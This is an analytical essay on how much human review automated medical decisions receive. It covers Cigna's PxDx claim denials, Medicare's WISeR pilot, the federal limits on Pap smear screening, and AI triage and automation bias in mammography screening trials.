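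Even if the change was real, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Someone who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies seems unlikely to forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like, but they may look less carefully when the software's marks are missing. A lapse of attention could reverse within weeks of working without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study can't distinguish the two. In either case, the immediate result is the same for a patient who depends on a reviewer to notice what the software missed.

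A hospital could watch for this decline by measuring its detection rate before it introduces the software, then continuing to do some procedures without the software and tracking the rate in those. A decline in any single doctor could take years to show, because even with more than 1,400 procedures, the Polish study could only narrow the fall to between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

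## Review in seconds: insurance denials and the legal limit on Pap smear reading

The doctors in the first Lahore trial had about twelve and a half minutes for each case, and many of them still followed the planted errors. At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, company doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica published these figures in 2023, after an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Automation bias, which means giving too much weight to the software's answer, hardly applies at that speed because the reviewer has nothing to weigh the answer against.

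After overworked laboratories missed cervical cancers in the 1980s, Congress ordered a cap on how many Pap smear slides one person may read in a day. For insurance denials, American lawmakers have mostly specified who must make the decision, without limiting how quickly they may make it.

### How a doctor refuses 50 claims in ten seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks claims against a list the company drew up. The list gives the illnesses for which Cigna considers each test or treatment acceptable. A claim arrives after the patient has been treated, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director signs the refusals electronically in batches,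 and each patient gets a letter in that doctor's name.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors never saw patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said, which is faster than the average of 1.2 seconds per claim in the documents. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that average. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

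The system saved money because the reviews were fast. Former executives said that a refusal handled in the usual way, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost even $200, it would have cost more than it saved. Telling the doctors to be more careful would therefore not have fixed much, because careful review would have removed the financial reason for refusing these claims.

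Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to elaborate. It added that nobody loses treatment, because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, acknowledged that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims, but argued that the software picked out only claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

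Muney's defence would work if the list were always right, but then the doctor's signature would add nothing and Cigna could have called the process automated. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, automatically reject claims with wrong codes, but they don't automatically reject claims on medical grounds. Medical need depends on facts that a pair of codes may leave out.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

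Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate and always won, 95% of the wrong refusals would stand. The doctor's signature doesn't reduce that number, because a doctor who sees only the software's verdict catches none of its errors.

### What the courts have decided so far

No court has yet ruled on whether these reviews were lawful. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) they accuse it of refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, which the patients were allowed to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's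 *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) records that one of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case by agreement in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, shows how slowly such a question reaches a judge. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its employees were giving evidence jointly for this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The two sides proposed to start arguing in late October 2026 over whether the plaintiffs may represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

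A suit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Staff held to such a target could have all the time and information they need and still have almost no freedom to disagree with the software. The plaintiffs allege that the tool overrode the judgement of patients' own physicians. UnitedHealth denies this and has said that the suit has no merit. It has also said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the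 plan.

In 2025 the judge allowed only the claims about breach of contract and good faith to continue. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) set out what UnitedHealth must disclose. The plaintiffs won wholly or partly on six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents may show whether managers enforced the target. By August 2026 the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year earlier.

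### Laws that name the person who decides

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use software in their reviews, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Federal law prevents state rules of this kind from applying to many employers' plans and to Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

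A rule that only specifies who must decide would probably change very little at Cigna. Many states already required a company doctor to review medical refusals when Cigna built PxDx, which is presumably why doctors signed them. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. Under the requirement, a doctor signed every refusal and was answerable for it, but did not examine the case.

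SB 1120 goes further by requiring the physician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who never opens the file can't do this, so a PxDx-style batch of denials would be hard to defend. Maryland's insurance regulator similarly told ProPublica that medical directors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with that state's older law.

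Enforcement is harder, because whether a doctor "considered" a file depends on what she was thinking. If she opens it for ten seconds and signs, it is hard to prove that she did not consider it. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not require a record of what she read. California does set time limits for these decisions, but they are maximums, meant to stop insurers from keeping patients waiting. An insurer short of doctors can appear to meet both the review requirement and the deadlines by having its doctors work faster. European law has a similar problem. It gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, but a token signature can mean that a decision was not based "solely" on it.

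### Medicare's trial of paid reviewers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, adopted a similar human-review rule for its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year programme that began in six states in January 2026. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine, skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

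According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a clinician must medically review any request for advance approval before the company refuses it, unless the refusal is for a technical error or missing information. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) notes that this fits the recent state laws. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent, and its published time frames set no minimum time for the clinician's review.

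The payment formula deserves a closer look, because it gives the companies a reason to want refusals. For each refusal of advance approval that stands, a company receives

payment = 0.25 × *B* × (1 − *w*) × *m*

where *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, *w* is the share of claims for it that Medicare's contractors already refused as unnecessary in 2025, and *m* is a quality multiplier. If *B* is $1,000 and *w* is 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $225. An approval earns it nothing. By contrast, Medicare's regular contractors are paid for what a review costs them, according to a copy of the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), so they gain nothing from refusing.

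CMS defends the arrangement in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A company loses its fee if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but the company earns only one fee per patient and treatment. It also bears the cost of every review, which CMS thinks will encourage it to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits decisions and can remove a company for poor performance. These rules make a wrongful refusal riskier for the company than it was for Cigna. But because the company pays for each review, it also saves money by making reviews shorter, and it still profits from refusals that nobody contests.

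The quality multiplier does little to offset this. It never falls below 0.9, so in the example above the worst possible score costs the company $22.50 per refusal, the same as nine minutes of a clinician's time at $150 an hour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the programme, also argues that the penalty is too small.

The first results show that the programme reduces treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline in the first half of 2026, and the other affected services by 19.5%. Neprash said the key unanswered question was whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.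 The same fall would result whether reviewers refused requests carefully or carelessly, or doctors stopped making them because of the paperwork.

Figures from Texas come closer to showing what the reviewers do. Healthcare Dive, reporting on EFF's lawsuit, says the company there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If the first figure is the software's verdict and the second is what clinicians decided before any letter went out, the clinicians reversed 22 of every 38 proposed refusals. The human-review rule would then be protecting many patients from rather poor software. But if doctors had already received the refusals and had to ask again, the clinicians' first review let through 22 refusals that a second review reversed, perhaps because the doctor had sent more documents in between. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the rule, and CMS could settle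 the matter by publishing how often clinicians overturn the software before the first letter and how long they take.

So far CMS has mainly pressed the companies to go faster. It ordered Virtix Health, which handles Washington state, to submit a corrective plan for missing its turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The delays do hurt people. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drove a total of ten hours to get one injection for his back. But a company that faces penalties for slow answers and none for hasty ones can catch up by spending less time on each review.

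One provision relieves the pressure without hurrying anyone. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can become exempt from review for at least a year, during which the company may check up to ten of their cases. This is automated approval with retrospective review, and it leaves the reviewing clinicians more time for other doctors' requests. CMS plans to expand WISeR, and in the summer of 2026 Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to end it, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

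### One hundred slides a day

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a laboratory spreads on a glass slide and stains. A trained screener, called a cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could be cancerous or become so. Most slides have no abnormal cells, and the rest may have only a few among tens of thousands. A tired screener can therefore miss a cancer while getting nearly every slide right. The woman is told that her result is normal, and she may learn of the mistake only years later, when she falls ill.

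In November 1987, Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some high-volume laboratories had their screeners read several times as many slides as experts recommended. Many of these laboratories paid screeners by the slide, so those who took the time to examine each one properly earned less. In the 1990s Chem-Bio, a laboratory in Wisconsin, pleaded no contest to reckless homicide after two women died of cervical cancer that its staff had missed on their smears.

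Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and federal regulators wrote the detailed rules in 1992. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, so a second job doesn't bring a second allowance. They must also spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours. Someone who screens for fewer hours gets a proportionate limit:

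maximum slides = hours spent screening × 100 / 8

A screener who works for four hours may read up to 50 slides. Laboratories must record the number of slides read and the hours worked, and an inspector can check these records without judging how hard the screener was concentrating.

The regulators added that 100 is an absolute maximum and that laboratories must not use it as a target. A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, sets each screener's limit based on their past accuracy and reassesses it at least every six months.

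Part of the evidence for the personal limit comes from rescreening. Before the laboratory reports its results, a senior colleague must recheck at least 10% of the cases that a screener called negative, some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. This protects few patients directly, because even a perfect second reader would catch only about one missed abnormality in ten, or slightly more if the higher-risk cases contain more of them. It is more useful for measuring the screener's accuracy. Suppose she calls 95 slides a day negative and is wrong about 1% of them. In six months, or 125 working days, the sample would contain about 1,190 slides and a dozen of her mistakes. That is enough to identify a screener who is much worse than her colleagues, but not one who is slightly worse.

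When a woman is found to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also review all her available negative slides from the previous five years. Because the diagnosis indicates which slides to recheck, the laboratory learns about misses that the random sample would probably never have included. Similarly, when an outside reviewer overturns a refusal, the insurer could check what else the same doctor signed that day.

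Finally, screeners take a yearly test on slides with known answers. They have two hours to read ten slides and need 90% to pass, and they fail if they call a serious abnormality normal. A person who fails a second time needs extra training, and someone else must recheck their slides until they pass. After a third failure, they must stop reading Pap smears until they have retrained and passed. Congress ordered the testing in 1988, but it didn't begin nationally until 2005.

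The test shows whether a screener can recognise cancer when she knows she is being tested on it and has twelve minutes a slide, two and a half times as long as she gets on a full working day. Congress had asked for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable, including unannounced tests. Mixing slides with known diagnoses into her ordinary work would come closer to that, though the laboratory would have to keep the made-up patients out of its real records. An insurance regulator could run a similar test quite cheaply by sending Cigna or a WISeR company a few hundred claims that an independent panel had already judged, and counting how many it wrongly refused.

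### When a machine has looked first

Laboratories now often scan slides by machine before a person sees them. The ThinPrep Imaging System, for example, picks out 22 small areas of each slide that seem most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at those areas and, if she finds nothing suspicious, may report the slide as normal without examining the rest.

How much work is that for the purposes of the limit? In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and CMS told laboratories to count as follows:

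- half a slide if the screener examines only the selected areas;
- one slide if she examines the whole slide by hand;
- one and a half if she examines the selected areas and then the whole slide.

A screener who checks only the selected areas on 120 slides, and checks the selected areas and then the whole slide on 20 more, has used 60 + 30 = 90 of her 100-slide limit. If no slide needs a full examination, she can review 200 in eight hours, an average of 144 seconds each.

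Counting each of these slides as half may let screeners read too many in a day. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using this system handled more than 100 slides a day. The counting method could also slightly discourage escalation, because a full examination triples the amount a slide counts toward the limit. A screener near her limit, with slides still waiting, has a reason to decide that an odd-looking cell is probably fine.

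Another machine, the FocalPoint, ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal, and the FDA allows laboratories to file up to a quarter of them as normal without human review. These slides don't count toward the limit. The laboratory has at least decided openly that no person will review them, whereas the PxDx denials were issued under a doctor's name.

### What a slower pace leaves open

| Task | Seconds per item | What the figure is |
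|---|---|---|
| Refusing a claim in PxDx, 2022 | 1.2 | average that ProPublica reported |
| Reading a Pap slide, selected areas only | 144 | fastest average the rules allow |
| Reading a whole Pap slide | 288 | fastest average the rules allow |
| Reading a slide in the yearly test | 720 | time available |

A screener reading whole slides at the fastest pace the rules allow has an average of 288 seconds for each, 240 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. At that pace of 100 a day, the medical director who refused 121,000 claims in two months would have needed 1,210 working days, or nearly five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a screener has to search the whole slide, while the software had already compared the codes. But the doctor was supposed to judge medical need, and reading even a short patient record takes minutes.

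A similar minimum seems affordable for insurers when treatments cost thousands of dollars, because most of these laws require a doctor only for refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million decisions on advance approval in 2024, or about 145,000 a day, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). If one in ten were a refusal, spending 288 seconds on each would take about 1,160 hours a day, the work of 145 doctors on eight-hour shifts across all these insurers. For a $350 blood test, an insurer might well decide to pay for the test instead.

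A limit on pace removes only one obstacle to control. It governs an average, so a screener may rush through 80 slides before lunch and spend the afternoon on the last 20. It can't keep her attentive through a long run of normal slides, or make up for a sample that missed the abnormal cells. A doctor at an insurer could satisfy a minimum time by leaving a file open without reading it. If her employer expects her to match the software's prediction, as UnitedHealth's staff allegedly had to, more time gives her no more freedom to disagree. Van Terheyden's second reviewer at Cigna evidently looked at his records and still gave a reason that made no sense. The cytology rules therefore combine the limit with rescreening, looking back at earlier slides and testing screeners. An insurance law that copied only the limit would lack most of what makes those rules effective.

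Any limit may also leave some cases that nobody has time to review. Slides can usually wait until the next day, but a patient in pain who needs approval for an injection can't wait so easily, and hiring more reviewers takes time. Lawmakers could require insurers to pay any claim that a doctor has not reviewed properly by the deadline. For the nerve test, that rule would have returned Cigna to its practice before 2014, when it paid every claim without opening a file. Cigna's own staff put the extra cost of doing so at about $2.4 million a year.

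## Breast cancer screening with fewer human readings

Pap smear laboratories guard against hurried screening by limiting how many slides one person reads, while breast screening programmes in Europe mostly have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Colleagues settle the doubtful cases. A large Swedish trial used software to decide which mammograms needed two readers. This cut human readings by almost half, and the radiologists found more cancers than under the usual system. Reducing human review therefore doesn't necessarily reduce human control. But in experiments, radiologists often adopt wrong suggestions from software.

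### Two readers and a meeting

In standard double reading, two radiologists each decide whether the mammogram looks suspicious. If neither finds it suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. Difficult or disputed examinations go either to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and jointly decide whether to recall her for further tests, or to arbitration, where another reader decides.

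European guidelines recommend double reading because one reader misses cancers that another would find, but the gain is modest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed the paper assumes, the second reading takes a radiologist about 45 hours for each extra cancer found. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and two readers still miss some cancers. When researchers go back to the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases.

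The two readings aren't always independent. They are in Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Malmö, where radiologists read the Swedish trial's images, the second reader can see what the first decided. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the same practice at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. A radiologist who knows that a colleague saw nothing may look less carefully, so dropping the second reading might do less harm in Sweden than in Germany.

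### How MASAI divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images either to standard double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

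The radiologist could see the score from the start, in her list of cases and on the screen. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until she finished her own reading and turned them on. The program also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. On high-risk images, the second radiologist saw the first one's assessment as well as the score. A person looked at every image, and only people decided whom to recall.

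Showing the score early was deliberate. Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that a radiologist who knew cancer was unlikely would raise fewer false alarms, and that one who knew it was likely would miss less. Their figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show how sharply the scores separated the examinations:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
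|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The examinations with two readers made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found.

### More cancers from fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI support (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 with standard reading (5.0 per 1,000), a detection rate 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 2.1% of the women in the AI group and 1.9% in the other. The AI group had 83 more recalls, of which 76 were additional cancers and only seven were additional false alarms. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other,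 a reduction of 44.2%, which at 50 readings an hour would save about 970 hours.

Some cancers grow so slowly that treating them only does harm, so finding more isn't automatically good. Most of the extra cancers found in the AI group were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't yet invaded the surrounding tissue, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

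The opposite worry is that single readers will miss dangerous tumours, which would appear later as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers in view of the work saved, and the upper limit falls just inside that margin. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* describes the rate as about 12% lower, which matches the observed ratio, but the data are also compatible with a rate 18% higher. AI-supported reading was therefore not much worse on this measure, but the trial did not establish whether it was better.

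Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They define it through the interval cancers:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, so those women were diagnosed earlier, and some might never have caused harm. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. The next round should help to distinguish them, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the extra ones were mostly cancers found earlier.

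### One clinic, one program, sixteen radiologists

All the readings in MASAI were done at one unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one version of one program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Two other prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found that adding AI to a single reader raised detection by only 4–5% compared with double reading. Hernström and colleagues think that different software, or a different way of using it, might explain the difference from MASAI. In a Spanish study they cite, radiologists recalled more than 6% of women even without AI, three times the Swedish rate, so software that leads to more recalls could do more harm there. Populations also differ, and MASAI didn't record race or ethnicity.

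The trial lasted only 20 months, and reading habits can keep changing for years. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the software too much. Radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% more over the whole trial, so the gain apparently grew towards the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the readers were getting used to the software and perhaps trusting it more, which helps while the software is right. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms to test updated versions of the software, but those tests won't show how radiologists read with the new versions.

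### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had already tested such trust directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast images that guides what doctors do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

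| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job but got fewer than half of these cases right, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience seems to help a good deal, though the group had only five people. A wrong category isn't necessarily a missed cancer, and the study, like the first Lahore trial, had no unaided group for comparison.

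AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a newer experiment that includes that comparison, a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten readers judged cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. This time the mistakes were the tool's own. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the absence of a mark reassured the readers, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy examinations that it had wrongly marked, the readers could overrule the false alarms, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

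The readers' eye movements hardly differed with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, so they may have looked at much the same things but dismissed more of them with AI. However, the AI round always came second, and readers who had become more reluctant to recall patients by then would show the same fall in sensitivity and rise in correct clearances.

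### How both results can hold

Low scores from MASAI's software were rarely wrong. About three-quarters of the examinations scored 1 to 7, and even if every interval cancer in the AI group had come from one of these, only about one low score in 450 would have missed a known cancer. In Dratsch and colleagues' main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A reader who let through 55% of the software's errors, as their most experienced group did, would get about 16 images in 100 wrong for this reason if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about one in 800 if one in 450 were. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference is very large. MASAI is therefore weak evidence that radiologists catch the software's misses, because there were so few to catch.

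The radiologists also got different information from the software: Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw a proposed answer to the question they had to decide, while those in MASAI saw a risk score and had to form their own view before turning on the marks. The MASAI radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, so they weren't simply following the score. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the software had caused no harmful automation bias. But that rate can't show whether radiologists trusted low scores too much, because that mistake leads to missed cancers. The later count of interval cancers is reassuring about missed cancers, though its margin of uncertainty is wide.

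Finally, the experiment's readers had no colleague to correct them, whereas MASAI had consensus meetings and a second reader for high-risk images. That second reader was hardly independent, since she saw both the score and the first reader's verdict, but the high score at least gave her a reason to look harder. A low score gives a reader reason to look less carefully, and in MASAI a single reader judged these images alone unless she asked for a consensus meeting.

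### About one cancer a day

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Someone who seldom finds anything tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

Suppose six in every 1,000 examinations show cancer and a radiologist reads 200 in a day, which takes four hours at 50 an hour. She would see 1.2 cancers a day on average, and none on about three days in ten. If she cleared every woman without looking at the images, she would be right 99.4% of the time.

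Triage changes how often a radiologist sees a cancer. At the rates in MASAI's first analysis, 200 examinations with a score of 10 would contain about 14 cancers that radiologists can find, and 200 with scores of 8 or 9 would contain about one. A radiologist who read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer every 25 working days. Triage therefore counteracts the prevalence effect for examinations with a score of 10, which contain most of the cancers, but makes it worse for the rest. Hiding the scores and mixing the examinations would even this out, but radiologists would then no longer pay extra attention to those with high scores.

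Reader experiments can't easily reproduce such long runs of images without cancer. In the July 2026 study, 40 of the 60 test cases were cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) included one woman with cancer for every healthy woman because they wanted to study the effect of high prevalence. Radiologists who expect cancer in every second image probably miss fewer cancers than they would in routine screening.

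### Before, beside or after the reader

In MASAI, the software assessed examinations before the radiologist did, which saves work but shapes her expectations. A programme can instead have the software read alongside one radiologist, replacing the second. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). One radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing the same kind of replacement (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

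A radiologist who can't see the software's score has a better chance of catching what the software misses. But colleagues at the consensus meeting then have to judge images that only the software flagged. If they routinely dismiss those images, the programme effectively relies on one reader. Hiding the output also means the radiologist can't use it during the reading, and Hernström and colleagues think that help may partly explain MASAI's larger gain.

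The software can also show its output after the reader has made her own assessment. This keeps it from influencing her first look but saves no readings, and she might not use the second look to check anything. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their answers after seeing AI output. Some changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so residents who felt surer may not have looked at the image again.

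### Images that nobody reads

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let software label low-risk examinations normal by itself, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine*, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it. The software was again Transpara. The trial's registration, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, proposed sending only examinations that scored above 7 to human readers.

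With this arrangement, radiologists read about a third of the examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the researchers applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the examinations of more than 30,000 women. Radiologists could therefore find cancers that the software would have discarded, though any that both missed could only emerge later. The 15% rise in detection is also a net figure, so extra cancers found in the examinations that people read could hide cancers missed in the rest.

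MASAI gives a rough idea of those losses. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, which at 50 examinations an hour is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. Finding an extra cancer through ordinary double reading takes less than half as long. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use the time elsewhere, but somebody has to choose the cut-off and take responsibility for it. If examinations with scores of 8 and 9 had also gone unread, 36 cancers would have been missed instead of six.

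A radiologist may also know things that the image doesn't show. Of the 440 recalls among MASAI's single-read examinations, 114 were for symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that lets software clear these images needs another way to act on what women report. Lång and colleagues also consider the legal position of AI as a standalone reader uncertain, and Gommers said that MASAI doesn't support replacing health professionals.

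Checking a sample afterwards would reveal very little. If radiologists had reread a random tenth of the low-scoring examinations, about 3,000, they could have expected to find 0.6 cancers. It would work better to trace every interval cancer back to its earlier score, much as Pap smear laboratories recheck old slides after a diagnosis, although the answer might come two years after the mammogram.

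## Automatic action within preset limits: laboratory results and insulin doses

In the Córdoba trial, software on its own labelled about two-thirds of mammograms normal, and nobody yet knows how many cancers that would miss in the long run. Clinical laboratories have let software release blood test results automatically for many years, and many people with type 1 diabetes wear pumps that adjust their insulin every few minutes. In both cases, people set limits in advance and the system acts alone within them. Control depends on how good those limits are and on what happens when the system receives wrong information.

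### A potassium result, rule by rule

The non-profit Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) writes guidelines for laboratories. Its *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* defines autoverification as using preset criteria to accept or reject results for automatic delivery to the patient's record. Without autoverification, a specialist or technician looks at every result before the doctor sees it.

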